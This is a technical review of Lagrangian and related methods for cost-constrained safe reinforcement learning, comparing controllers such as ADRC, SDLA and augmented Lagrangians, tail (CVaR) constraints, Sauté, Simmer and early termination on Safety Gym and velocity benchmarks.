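The main benchmark has 12 tasks, which pair the Car, Racecar and Ant robots with Goal, Button, Push and Circle, and it sets a cost limit of 25. Four learning algorithms trained on each task for 4 million steps, with five seeds. The violation rate here is the share of training episodes with a cost above 25, rather than the share of updates. The table gives this rate for PPO on four of the tasks, followed in brackets by the average cost over all of training.

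| Robot and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Button | 90% (84.1) | 85% (69.0) | 50% (34.2) |
| Car, Circle | 47% (33.5) | 53% (31.2) | 21% (18.9) |
| Racecar, Goal | 81% (54.2) | 72% (49.0) | 47% (30.1) |
| Racecar, Push | 58% (35.5) | 71% (49.7) | 47% (29.4) |

ADRC's violation rate was 33% to 60% lower than PID's on these tasks, but its average cost was still above the limit on three of them. With DDPG as the learning algorithm, the Car robot exceeded the limit on the Button task in about 99% of episodes under either controller.

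The abstract of *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports larger cuts, of up to 74% in the violation rate, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost, but does not say what they are relative to. The figures match a test of different gains with PPO and Racecar on Goal, where PID's violation rate was 79.25% and ADRC's was 20.43% with k₁ at 0.01 instead of the default 0.1. The comparison is therefore between the best of three ADRC settings and a single PID setting. An appendix table lists the same ADRC results under TRPO and Car on Push, where the cut relative to PID would be 47%.

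The paper defines the size of violations as the average excess in episodes that break the limit, but its numbers are consistent only if the average includes every episode. The reported size therefore falls when there are fewer violations, even if each is just as large. Dividing the reported size by the violation rate gives an average excess of about 30 unsafe steps in PID's violating episodes and 12 in ADRC's, a reduction of about 59%.

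PID control could also have done better with other gains. For the Car robot on the Push task, raising the derivative gain from 0.01 to 1 lowered the violation rate from 67% to 51%.

Both of ADRC's additions seem to help. With PPO and Racecar on Goal, removing one raised the violation rate from 33% to 54% and removing the other raised it to 65%, although the paper's tables are inconsistent about which removal gave which figure. But results varied widely between sets of runs. With Car on Button, the full method had a violation rate of 94% in this test and 50% in the main one.

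Lower cost during training sometimes came with lower reward. Replacing PID with ADRC in TRPO on Hopper reduced average cost from 24.4 to 12.0, but also reduced average reward by 25%. Adding ADRC to RCPO, an older Lagrangian algorithm, eliminated violations on HalfCheetah but lowered the final policy's return by 29%.

In one 5,000-step test run of Car on Circle, the final TRPO policies took 496 unsafe steps with the ordinary multiplier, 320 with PID and 132 with ADRC. A limit of 25 per 1,000 steps allows 125, so ADRC's policy was slightly above the limit and the other two were far above it.

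That fits the theory, which predicts that cost converges to the limit if the disturbance eventually stops changing. If the disturbance keeps changing, the paper proves only that cost ends up within a band around the target. Cost is then guaranteed to stay below the limit only if the target ends up far enough below the limit, which amounts to a deliberate margin.

### A fresh multiplier in every round

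For a fixed policy, the exact multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as cost passes the limit. Yu and colleagues replace the jump with a gradual rise in Structural Dual Adaptation (SDLA). After each batch of episodes, SDLA picks the λ between 0 and 10 that minimizes

τ log(average of exp((R_i − λC_i)/τ)) + λ(d − c̄) + λ²/(2β)

Here R_i and C_i are the total discounted reward and cost of episode i, and c̄ is the batch's average cost. The settings τ and β are 1 and 0.1 by default. The function has a single minimum, which a short search finds to within about 0.02. At the minimum,

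λ = β(c̄ + m − d)

unless this value falls outside the permitted range. The quantity m is another average of the episode costs, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return, R_i − λC_i. The penalty is positive exactly when c̄ + m is greater than d, with m calculated at λ = 0.

If every episode has the same cost c, both averages equal c and the rule becomes

λ = β(2c − d)

The penalty therefore starts when the cost reaches half the limit. With d = 25 and β = 0.1, λ is zero up to a cost of 12.5, 1.5 at a cost of 20, and 2.5 at the limit. If costs vary and the most rewarding episodes are also the most dangerous, m is higher than c̄ and the penalty starts at a lower average cost. For example, a batch with an average cost of 10 gets a penalty if m is 20.

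With τ at 1, an episode whose penalized return is 10 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times as much weight. When returns differ by that much, m is nearly equal to the cost of the episode with the highest penalized return.

SDLA keeps no running total, so it avoids the lag that makes the ordinary update oscillate. For equal costs, it is a proportional controller with a target of d/2. Without an integral term, cost settles above that target, at

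d/2 + λ*/(2β)

where λ* is the multiplier that holds cost steady. In the numerical example, λ* is 0.5 and cost settles at 15. On a task that needs a λ of 4, cost would settle at 32.5, above the limit. It settles exactly at the limit only if λ* equals βd, or 2.5 with these settings.

Yu and colleagues' test of different β values on Ant can be used to check this formula. The first measured cost implies a λ* of about 1.45, and the table's predictions for the other costs use that value.

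| β | Predicted cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | used to estimate λ* | 19.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.9 | 12.4 |
| 1 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| 2 | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 11.7 |
| no quadratic term | 12.5 | 12.3 |

The standard deviations across seeds are between 2 and 6, which is too large to confirm the exact predictions. But the costs for larger β are clearly closer to half the limit than to the limit itself. Return stayed between 3,086 and 3,200, so the choice of β had little effect on return in this task.

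### How much of SDLA's gain comes from aiming lower

Yu and colleagues measured how often cost exceeded the limit of 25 during training. On Ant, it did so in 38.7% of updates with PPO-Lagrangian and 6.7% with SDLA. On Walker2d, the rates were 41.7% and 13.0%. SDLA also cut the average excess, counting updates below the limit as zero, from 3.25 to 0.18 on Ant and from 4.90 to 1.41 on Walker2d. Cost also crossed the limit less often with SDLA. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as PPO-Lagrangian's, so cost can become steadier even when the multiplier varies more.

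The final policies differed less. The table gives return, with cost in brackets, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SDLA |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,206 (22.5) | 3,200 (19.7) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,940 (18.7) | 3,027 (19.8) |
| Hopper | 962 (14.0) | 1,682 (14.7) |
| Swimmer | 64.7 (28.0) | 115.8 (20.4) |
| Walker2d | 2,982 (13.5) | 3,147 (14.2) |

Yu and colleagues tested whether a lower target explains the improvement by using a version with a fixed center at d/2. This version sets λ = 0.2 × (m − d/2), which equals SDLA's rule when all episodes have the same cost. They also tested a version centered on the full limit. The table gives violation rates, with final costs in brackets.

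| Task | Centered on d | Centered on d/2 | SDLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 52.9% (51.4) | 24.8% (25.5) | 6.7% (19.7) |
| Swimmer | 77.9% (28.8) | 74.1% (23.7) | 27.1% (20.4) |

Moving the center to d/2 accounts for about 60% of the total drop in violations on Ant, but less than a tenth on Swimmer. These shares are approximate because the version centered on d used a β of 10 on Swimmer, 100 times SDLA's.

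The rest of the gain comes from including the batch's plain average cost. The fixed-center version uses only m, which can depend on one episode, while SDLA weights m and the plain average equally, which probably makes it less sensitive to noise. On Ant, the average change in λ was about the same for both, but the largest 5% of changes were at least 0.36 with SDLA and at least 0.42 with the fixed-center version.

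In the Doom benchmark, SDLA's final cost was below the limit in all 18 settings, ranging from 6% to 93% of it. SDLA also had the highest return in every setting among the methods that met the limit. In one Armament Burden setting, it earned twice the PID version's return at a quarter of the cost. A lower cost target can't by itself explain the higher returns.

### A quadratic term with a memory

Augmented Lagrangian methods keep the running total and add a quadratic penalty to the policy's objective. The usual form for a limit is

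J_r − (max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d))² − λ²) / (2ρ)

where ρ sets the strength of the quadratic part. After the policy update, λ becomes max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d)).

The extra term in an augmented Lagrangian damps oscillation as a proportional term would, and so does the older quadratic penalty. The penalty for each additional unsafe step is max(0, λ + ρ(J_c − d)), where λ is the stored multiplier, ρ is the penalty coefficient, J_c is the policy's cost and d is the limit. This is also the next value of λ. If λ is 0.5, ρ is 0.05 and the limit is 25, the penalty per unsafe step is 1 at a cost of 35, 0.25 at a cost of 20 and zero at a cost of 15 or below.

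The quadratic term also breaks ties between policies. In the coin example, the careful policy, the fast policy and every mixture of them scored 15 on the ordinary Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier of 0.2. With ρ at 0.004, the careful policy scores 13.75 and the fast policy 3.75, while the mixture that exactly meets the limit still scores 15. The extra term is zero at the limit, so the best permitted policy keeps its score and no longer ties with the others.

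*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to diffusion policies, which refine random noise into an action over several steps. A diffusion policy can give high probability to two quite different actions in the same state, which the usual Gaussian policy can't.

Each refinement step in the method follows the slope of the Lagrangian as a function of the action. The ordinary Lagrangian's surface was so irregular that training became unstable and λ kept swinging. The quadratic term smooths the surface by adding curvature near the cost limit. With this term, the agents met their limits on every Safety Gym and velocity task tested.

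When Cheng and colleagues added the quadratic term to Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) with a Gaussian policy instead of the diffusion policy, results didn't consistently improve. They attribute this to the narrow range of behavior that a Gaussian can represent.

They also state that the quadratic term leaves the optimal distribution of actions unchanged. But their version applies the term to each action's predicted future cost, so when λ is positive, the term is zero only for actions whose predicted cost equals the limit. In some of their runs λ ended at zero, which suggests that penalizing individual actions was enough to keep the average cost within the limit.

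*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a stricter problem, in which the agent must stay safe from every starting state. Each state then needs its own multiplier, so a neural network has to supply them. Raising the network's output for one dangerous state can also raise it for safe states nearby, and later training can erase penalties that are still needed.

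Zhang and colleagues' method first calculates the value that the augmented update would give each multiplier, then trains the network to reproduce those values. Whenever violations remain too large, it also multiplies ρ by a fixed factor, up to a maximum. They report that the method is safer and achieves higher return than existing methods. Their convergence proof assumes that each policy update finds the exact optimum, and that return is concave and cost convex in the policy, which is rarely true of neural networks.

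### When the cost estimate is too low

A controller can only be as accurate as its cost measurements. PPO gathers new episodes in every round and can average their actual costs. Off-policy algorithms such as SAC also learn from stored experience that older policies collected. They therefore need less interaction with the environment, but their policy updates depend on a critic's prediction of the cost of the current policy's actions.

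Errors in this prediction don't cancel out, because training favors actions with low estimated costs, including those whose cost the critic underestimates. Suppose the critic's estimates are 10 too low and the algorithm also uses them to update λ. The multiplier then stops rising when the estimated cost is 25, although the true cost is 35. Better damping would smooth the policy's approach to that cost but wouldn't correct the error.

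The usual correction is to overestimate the cost deliberately. Zhang and colleagues train two cost critics and use the larger prediction. Cheng and colleagues average several critics, which reduces random error but not error that all the critics share. Wu and colleagues' Conservative Augmented Lagrangian (2024) combines a quadratic term with a cost critic, which Yu and colleagues describe as calibrated for off-policy learning.

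Updating λ from real episodes keeps the critic's bias out of the multiplier, even if the critic remains biased. The SAC version of SDLA updates λ this way. Its policy update uses the smaller of two cost predictions, which makes underestimates more likely, but its final costs on the five velocity tasks were between 12.9 and 17.5. The ordinary Lagrangian version of SAC ended above the limit of 25 on three of these tasks, with costs of 42.5 on Ant, 43.7 on HalfCheetah and 30.7 on Walker2d. SDLA's lower target probably contributed to the difference.

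A conservative cost estimate can also make the true cost settle below the limit. If the critic used to update λ overestimates cost by 5, the true cost settles at 20 when the limit is 25.

### Guarantees for the last policy

The standard guarantee for the ordinary update covers the average of all policies produced in training. To guarantee that the last policy converges, some algorithms add a term that pulls λ back toward zero. With a strength of ν, the update becomes

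new λ = max(0, λ + K(J_c − d − νλ))

Adding a leak term to the multiplier's update gradually reduces the influence of old errors, so the oscillations die out. But once the multiplier λ settles, the cost J_c must equal d + νλ, where d is the cost limit and ν is the leak coefficient. The cost therefore stays above the limit whenever λ is positive.

In the numerical example, with K at 0.01 and ν at 2, cost settles only 1 above the limit, but the swings take about 69 updates, or three and a half cycles, to halve. Critical damping needs a ν of about 63, and cost then settles almost 32 above the limit. Proofs therefore need either a small ν or a correction for the error it causes. A proportional term provides the same damping without this error.

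Ding and colleagues proved convergence of this kind in 2023, according to Yu and colleagues. Their algorithm, RPG-PD, combines the pull on λ with a bonus for randomness in the policy, and it updates the policy and λ at the same speed. Earlier proofs needed λ to update much more slowly than the policy. In 2024, Montenegro and colleagues proved convergence for C-PG, which regularizes only the multiplier. Their proof requires a form of gradient domination, which means roughly that a policy can't be far from optimal when its gradient is close to zero.

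SDLA also has a last-policy guarantee. Its quadratic term λ²/(2β) is a pull of this type, with ν = 1/β. By itself, the term would let cost settle above the limit, as in the version centered on d, whose cost on Ant ended at twice the limit. Adding the batch's average cost lowers the level at which cost settles. Yu and colleagues prove that the policy and λ converge if the policy is a table of action probabilities with a bonus for randomness, and if neither reacts too strongly to changes in the other. Their proof doesn't cover neural networks.

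Optimistic methods damp the swings without moving the target. They extrapolate from the last two errors:

new λ = max(0, λ + K(2 × present error − previous error))

Without the floor at zero, these updates would add up to an integral term and a proportional term, both with gain K. In the example, with K at 0.01, each swing is about 40% smaller than the one before. Full optimistic methods extrapolate the policy's gradient in the same way.

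### Tuning, assumptions and resting points

| Method | Settings to choose | Main assumptions of the theory | Where cost settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADRC | k₁, k₂ and the target's speed | The disturbance changes at a limited rate | At the limit, or in a band around it |
| SDLA | β, τ and a maximum for λ | Tabular policy, weak coupling between policy and λ | At d/2 + λ*/(2β) if episode costs are equal |
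| Augmented Lagrangian | ρ, or a schedule for raising it | Concave return, convex cost and exact policy updates | At the limit if the penalty uses average cost |
| Regularized multiplier | K, ν and often a bonus for randomness | Tabular policy or gradient domination | Above the limit by νλ* |

None of these methods removes tuning entirely. ADRC replaces PID's three gains with three other settings, and its results are still sensitive to them. With PPO and Racecar on Goal, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 63% depending on the target's speed, although every speed did better than the PID baseline. SDLA has no step size for λ, but its default β suits only some tasks because the right value depends on the optimal multiplier, which is not known in advance.

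The published tests don't establish which method damps oscillation best. Yu and colleagues compare SDLA with PID control in Doom but not on the velocity tasks, and neither paper tests SDLA against ADRC. A controller that aims for a cost of 15 will break a limit of 25 less often than one that aims for 25, even if both oscillate equally. To separate damping from caution, an experiment has to give every controller the same effective target, which Yu and colleagues attempt with their fixed center at d/2.

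## What an average limit permits, and how to hold cost below it

A controller can hold the average cost per episode exactly at the limit while single episodes go far over it. A stricter limit lowers the average, but reducing cost in the worst episodes may require a different kind of constraint.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose the cost limit is 25. A moderate policy incurs a cost of 10 in half of its episodes and 40 in the other half. A disaster-prone policy incurs a cost of 500 in one episode out of 20 and none in the rest.

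| | Moderate | Disaster-prone |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 25 | 25 |
| Episodes above 25 | 50% | 5% |
| Average of the worst tenth of episodes | 40 | 250 |
| Standard deviation | 15 | 109 |

The ordinary multiplier update treats these policies alike. J_c − d is zero for both, so λ stays where it is.

An average limit of 25 does restrict how common very costly episodes can be. Because costs can't be negative, at most a share 25/x of episodes can cost x or more. At most 5% can cost 500 or more, so the disaster-prone policy has as many episodes at that cost as the limit allows. The limit restricts small excesses much less, since 96% of episodes could cost 26.

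*WCSAC* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two-step episodes. At each step the agent can move, which brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay, which brings neither. The limit is 1.95. A policy that moves 90% of the time has an average cost of 1.8, which is within the limit, but it moves twice in 81% of episodes, and each of those costs 2. A policy that used the whole allowance would move 97.5% of the time and exceed 1.95 in 95% of episodes.

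### What the worst episodes cost

The excess in that example is tiny, but Yang and colleagues measured much larger ones. They trained a Point robot to reach a fixed goal near a fixed hazard, with a cost limit of 15, and tested the final policies on 300 episodes. SAC-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to Soft Actor-Critic, had an average cost of 14.3. Its worst 30 episodes averaged 141.8, and the other 270 averaged about 0.1.

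Plain SAC, which ignored the cost, had a higher average cost (21.7) but a much lower cost in its worst tenth of episodes (56.5). In this test, the multiplier lowered the average, but the worst episodes became more than twice as costly. Some robots got stuck inside the hazard early in training, and a few such episodes at the end could explain the result.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026) made the same comparison in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, using Safety-Gymnasium with a limit of 25. They tested each final policy on 100 episodes and averaged the results over seeds.

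| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| Point, Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| Point, Goal, level 1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| Point, Push, level 1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| Walker2d | SAC-Lagrangian | 1,273 | 1.6 | 6.8 |

On Push, the robot's average cost was a third of the limit, but the cost in its worst tenth of episodes was three times the limit, even though it earned no reward. These agents trained for only 1 million steps, a tenth as long as the Point agents in the original Safety Gym tests, so longer training might have lowered some of the costs. Still, a low average doesn't rule out episodes far over the limit.

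### Long runs of unsafe steps

An episode's total cost also doesn't show how its unsafe steps are spread over time. Clipping the edge of a hazard 25 times, for one step each, adds the same cost as sitting in one for 25 steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes a metric that distinguishes these cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

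The measure divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each training episode by the episode's length. It takes the highest value in each batch of episodes, then averages these values across batches, separately for each third of training. The published figures average only the worst tenth of batches.

EMCC can rank methods in the opposite order from final cost. On Circle with the Point robot, SAC-Lagrangian had a final cost of 182 and WCSAC, the worst-case method of Yang and colleagues, had 93. But in the last third of training, EMCC was 0.21 for SAC-Lagrangian and 0.64 for WCSAC. In WCSAC's worst batches, the robot spent almost two thirds of an episode in one unbroken violation.

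Both of those algorithms used batches of one episode, while TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO used batches of 10 or 20. The highest of 20 values is usually larger than a single value even if the agents behave identically, so comparisons between the two groups are biased against TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

A low EMCC doesn't prove that an agent is safe either. In a simple two-dimensional test with a cost limit of 5, TRPO-Lagrangian had some of the lowest EMCC values late in training, but its final cost was about 9. It had learned a short path straight through the forbidden region.

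### Extra caution on some prompts

Average limits cause a similar problem in language models. Safe RLHF, a 2023 fine-tuning method, scores each response with a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and uses a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost. The cost is positive for harmful responses and negative for harmless ones, so a very cautious answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another.

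*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average cost. In its experiments, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe in the last steps of Safe RLHF training. For instance, if a third of responses cost 2 and the rest cost −1, the average is zero.

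Rectified Policy Optimization replaces each cost C with max(0, C) and requires the average of these values to be zero. In the example, the average becomes 0.67, which breaks the constraint. Safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones, so the policy meets the constraint only if every response is safe. By the end of training, only a few responses per batch were still unsafe.

This constraint leaves no allowance for unsafe responses. Because the error is never negative, the ordinary update would raise the multiplier λ whenever any response was unsafe and would never lower it. The guarantee depends on the cost model's accuracy, since a harmful response with a negative score still counts as safe.

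A robot's cost can't be negative, but an episode that costs less than 25 still offsets one that costs more, just as a very cautious answer offsets a harmful one. If we count only the excess in each episode, max(0, C − 25), the average is 7.5 for the moderate policy and 23.75 for the disaster-prone one.

### Training to a stricter limit

The simplest way to lower cost is to train with a margin. A designer who needs an average cost of at most 25 might set the limit at 20. Process engineers call this gap a back-off. They run a plant far enough inside its limits that ordinary disturbances don't push it past them.

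The margin has to cover the swings that the multiplier causes, so better damping allows a smaller margin. In the numerical example from earlier sections, a critically damped multiplier overshoots its target by 5.8, so a target of 19.2 keeps the peak at 25. Without damping, the overshoot is 15.8, so the target has to be 9.2.

It also has to cover noise. Suppose the algorithm measures cost over 30 episodes per round, and the designer wants no more than about 5% of those measurements to exceed 25 once training has settled. If episode costs have a standard deviation of σ and aren't too skewed, the margin for n episodes is about

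1.65 × σ/√n

For the moderate policy, the margin below the cost limit of 25 is 4.5. Lowering the policy's two costs to 5.5 and 35.5 gives an average of 20.5, and about 5% of batches then have an average cost above the limit. Measuring four times as many episodes would halve the margin needed.

The formula fails for the disaster-prone policy. A batch of 30 episodes has an average cost of 16.7 with one disaster and 33.3 with two, so the designer has to make two disasters in the same batch rare. That means reducing disasters from 5% of episodes to about 1.2%, which lowers the average cost to 6. The margin is then 19, more than four times as large as for the moderate policy.

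The margin can be much smaller if only the average cost over the whole training run has to stay within the limit. In the numerical example, the ordinary update keeps that average within 0.1 of its target after 1,000 updates, so a margin of 0.1 is enough, although cost can still swing as widely as before.

Keeping every policy within the limit from the start of training requires prior knowledge, which a new agent lacks. *DOPE* (2021) therefore assumes that the designer can supply a baseline policy known to be safe.

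*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a safe policy as a fallback. At each step, its algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the fallback's future cost, and it switches to the fallback before the sum reaches the limit d. With high probability, this keeps the expected cost within the limit even during training. The pessimistic estimate leaves a margin below the limit, which should shrink as the agent learns more about its environment.

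### What a margin costs

Adding a margin has the same effect as setting a stricter limit, so a well-trained agent's cost settles at the stricter value. The best return is a concave function of the limit, so a margin m lowers the best return by at least m times λ*, the optimal multiplier at the original limit. In the coin example, a margin of 5 lowers return from 15 to 14. The loss can be much larger on tasks such as Goal, where lowering the limit from 25 to 10 cut PPO-Lagrangian's return by about 70%.

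SDLA's early penalty works like a margin whose size depends on the task. An ordinary margin is easier to interpret because the designer chooses the target directly.

Tetteh and Fleming tested whether a margin also controls the worst episodes. They trained with limits of 25, 10 and 5, and looked for policies whose worst tenth of episodes had an average cost of no more than 25. On Hopper, a limit of 5 achieved this for both PPO-Lagrangian and SAC-Lagrangian. On HalfCheetah, a limit of 10 worked for SAC-Lagrangian, but none of the three worked for PPO-Lagrangian.

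The successful HalfCheetah policy had a return of 1,693. A different method, which used a fixed multiplier, had a return of 2,868 at zero cost, so the stricter limit didn't lead to the best safe policy. On Hopper, even the worst tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's episodes had zero cost, so the policy ended well below its limit of 5. Each of these Lagrangian results comes from a single seed.

### Limiting the worst episodes

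A tail constraint limits the worst episodes directly. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the most expensive share α of episodes. At α = 0.1 it is the average of the worst tenth, and at α = 1 it is the ordinary average. The constraint becomes

CVaR_α ≤ d

With α at 0.1 and d at 25, the disaster-prone policy would have to reduce its disasters to one episode in 200, which lowers its average cost to 2.5. The moderate policy could keep its low-cost episodes at 10 and reduce the cost of the others to 25, for an average of 17.5. Policies that meet the same tail limit can therefore have very different average costs.

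When a tail constraint binds, the best permitted policy still has a tail cost equal to the limit d. Suppose a policy's tail cost is below d, and it switches to the highest-return policy in a small share p of episodes. If no episode can cost more than 1,000, the switch raises the tail cost by at most 1,000p/α, so a small enough p increases return while keeping the tail cost below d. The agent therefore has the same incentive to use its allowance, but the allowance now applies to its worst episodes.

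WCSAC puts this into practice by changing SAC-Lagrangian's cost critic:

1. The critic predicts a distribution of future costs instead of only the mean.
2. The algorithm calculates the average of the worst share α of that distribution.
3. λ rises when this tail estimate is above the limit and falls when it is below.
4. The policy maximizes predicted reward minus λ times the tail estimate.

The critic discounts future costs, so the limit must be converted to a discounted value too. For episodes of 1,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99, a limit of 25 becomes 2.5. The conversion assumes that cost builds up evenly through the episode, which is rarely true, so meeting the converted limit doesn't guarantee that the worst episodes cost at most 25.

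The original version assumes a normal distribution, where the average of the worst tenth is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. For the disaster-prone policy, this formula gives 216, but the true value is 250. For the worst twentieth (α = 0.05), it gives 250, but the true value is 500.

In the test with one hazard and a cost limit of 15, WCSAC with α set to 0.1 had an average cost of 14.3 in its worst tenth, compared with 141.8 for SAC-Lagrangian. Its return was also lower, at −0.43 compared with 0.27. With α set to 0.9, WCSAC had a higher return (0.56) and a lower average cost (4.2) than SAC-Lagrangian, though its worst tenth averaged 31.4.

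Yang, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic*, replaced the normal distribution with a network that learns the quantiles of the cost distribution. The table compares limiting the average cost over all episodes with limiting it over the worst half, using the same type of critic and ten seeds. Each entry gives the return, then in brackets the average cost over all episodes and over the worst half.

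| Task and limit | Limit on the average | Limit on the worst half |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard, 8 | 0.46 (7.8, 9.6) | 0.40 (5.1, 7.2) |
| Point, Goal, 25 | 15.46 (23.4, 28.7) | 9.23 (20.8, 22.6) |
| Car, Button, 25 | 1.40 (24.0, 32.3) | 0.64 (16.0, 20.1) |

The tail constraint reduced return by 13%, 40% and 54%. Agents with this constraint ended at 81% to 90% of the new limit, slightly further below it than the agents with an average limit. In simpler tests, the gap widened as α fell.

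The version with a normal distribution failed on Goal. The worst half of its episodes had an average cost of 38.3, but λ had become small because the critic predicted that the policy was safe. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) identifies the same weakness and updates λ from the costs of completed episodes instead. However, measured tails are noisy, since the worst tenth of a batch of 30 episodes is only three episodes.

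### Tasks where stronger constraints fail

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stronger constraints on Goal with the Point robot, including two that updated λ from the measured costs of completed episodes. No policy they tested brought the worst tenth down to 25. As the penalty grew, return approached zero, but the worst tenth still had an average cost of more than about 130.

Differences in the limit and in training length may explain why this result seems to conflict with that of Yang and colleagues on the same task. A limit on the worst half is easier to meet than one on the worst tenth, and Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps, while Tetteh and Fleming trained for at most 1 million.

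Velocity tasks were easier. With a tail-sensitive version of SAC, the average cost of the worst tenth was at most 1.0 on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, far below the limit of 25. Those agents had a fixed multiplier, so no feedback raised their cost toward the limit when it was below it.

Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a method can control the cost tail when the agent can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. Every test episode on HalfCheetah met the limit, compared with 7% on Button. Even a high share may not be enough, since the worst tenth of episodes on Goal with two hazards averaged a cost of 116 although 94% of episodes met the limit. At least one method controlled the tail on each velocity task and none did on any navigation task, so other differences between the two kinds of task could also explain the pattern.

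### Showing the agent its remaining allowance

A policy usually can't observe how much cost it has already incurred in an episode. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* with a robot whose two possible routes through a hazard cross. Each route stays within the limit, but switching routes at the crossing can exceed it. The right choice at the crossing depends on how the robot got there, which its sensors don't show.

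The method in Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' *Sauté RL* (2022) adds the remaining allowance to the policy's inputs. As a share of the limit, it starts at z₀ = 1 and follows

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t/d

where c_t is the cost of step t. With a limit of 25, z is 0.6 after 10 unsafe steps and −0.04 after 26. While z is zero or above, the agent gets its normal reward. Once z is negative, it gets a fixed penalty at every remaining step instead.

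The method changes the environment, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train on it, and there is no multiplier to oscillate. The limit applies to each episode separately, so a low-cost episode can't offset a high-cost one. In theory, as the penalty grows without bound, the best policy meets the limit with probability one, provided some policy can.

With a finite penalty n for each remaining step, an agent that exceeds its allowance with 900 steps left loses 900n, but with 10 steps left it loses only 10n. A small penalty may therefore not deter violations near the end. In a double-pendulum balancing test, increasing n from 0 to 100 reduced violations, but values of 10,000 and above produced more outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems.

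On the double pendulum, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO also met the limit on average by favoring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. The Sauté version of TRPO performed best overall. In a Safety Gym test with a limit of 20, its return matched TRPO-Lagrangian's in most episodes, but a few episodes in which the agent put safety first lowered the average. A few episodes still broke the limit.

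Sauté did not solve the harder navigation problem. Tetteh and Fleming tested four versions of Sauté on Goal, and return collapsed in the same way.

The mixing argument doesn't apply to a limit on each episode's cost, because occasionally switching to the highest-return policy would break the limit in those episodes. The best policy's average cost can therefore be below d, and it equals d only if every episode has a cost of exactly d.

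Observing the remaining allowance still helps an agent use more of it. When Sootla and colleagues hid z from the double-pendulum policy but kept the penalty, cost fell well below the limit and the agent did worse at the task. Without z, the policy could not adjust to the remaining allowance and had to be cautious all the time. On a simpler pendulum that always started near the same position, hiding z mattered much less, because the allowance ran down in nearly the same way in every episode.

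### Loosening the limit during training

Sauté doesn't prevent violations while the agent is learning. Simmer, a later method by Sootla and colleagues, starts with a stricter limit and gradually raises it to the intended one. The idea came from experiments in which stricter limits produced smaller bursts of cost.

A fixed schedule can't respond if cost rises unexpectedly, so Simmer has two adaptive versions. One uses a PI controller that raises the limit when measured cost is below a reference value and lowers it when cost is above, with a cap on the size of each change. The other uses Q-learning to choose after each round whether to raise, lower or keep the limit.

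Simmer's controller adjusts the limit, whereas the controller in PID Lagrangian methods adjusts the penalty. Sootla and colleagues report that Simmer can make training safer both when the limit applies to the average and when it applies to every episode. Simmer assumes that the agent can solve the task even at the strictest limit. If it can't, it may learn only to stand still in the early rounds.

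Simmer's margin disappears by the end of training, so the method doesn't permanently reduce return or make the final policy more cautious. An agent with a limit on average cost still has an incentive to settle at the original limit.

### Ending the episode

Early termination is a cruder way to enforce a cost limit on each episode. The environment adds up the cost as the episode runs and ends the episode as soon as the total exceeds the limit, d. If each unsafe step costs 1 and d is 25, no episode can cost more than 26, even during training.

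An agent that ends the episode by exceeding its allowance loses the reward it would have earned in the remaining steps. If it earns 0.03 per step in a 1,000-step episode, it loses 27 by exceeding the allowance at step 100 but only 0.3 at step 990. Near the end, a shortcut that exceeds the allowance but gains 0.5 would therefore increase its total reward. If the remaining steps would bring negative rewards, the agent benefits from ending the episode and may learn to use up its allowance as fast as possible.

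Termination can also slow learning. An unskilled agent that exceeds its allowance after 100 steps never practices the other 900. As with Sauté, the agent gains nothing by leaving allowance unused, but if it can't see the running total, it has to stay well below the limit to avoid losing the rest of the episode.

Short episodes also make average cost harder to interpret. Hopper's episodes end when the robot falls. Eckel and colleagues found that early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had low cost but much shorter episodes than an algorithm with higher cost, so it looked safer partly because its robot fell sooner.

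The hard cap holds only where someone can stop the agent. A simulator can end an episode at any step, but a car in traffic still has to get off the road safely. If training episodes always ended when the allowance ran out, the policy was never trained on what to do next.

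## Whether trained policies use up the cost they are allowed

When cost ends near the limit, it is natural to say that the agent had a budget and spent it. Three different mechanisms could produce that result:

- **Reward:** unsafe steps bring reward, so a reward-maximizing agent takes as many as training lets it.
- **The multiplier:** the penalty shrinks whenever cost is below the limit, which lets cost rise again.
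- **An internal allowance:** the policy itself keeps track of how much cost it may still incur, and acts on that number.

Only an internal allowance would make "spending a budget" a literal description of the policy.

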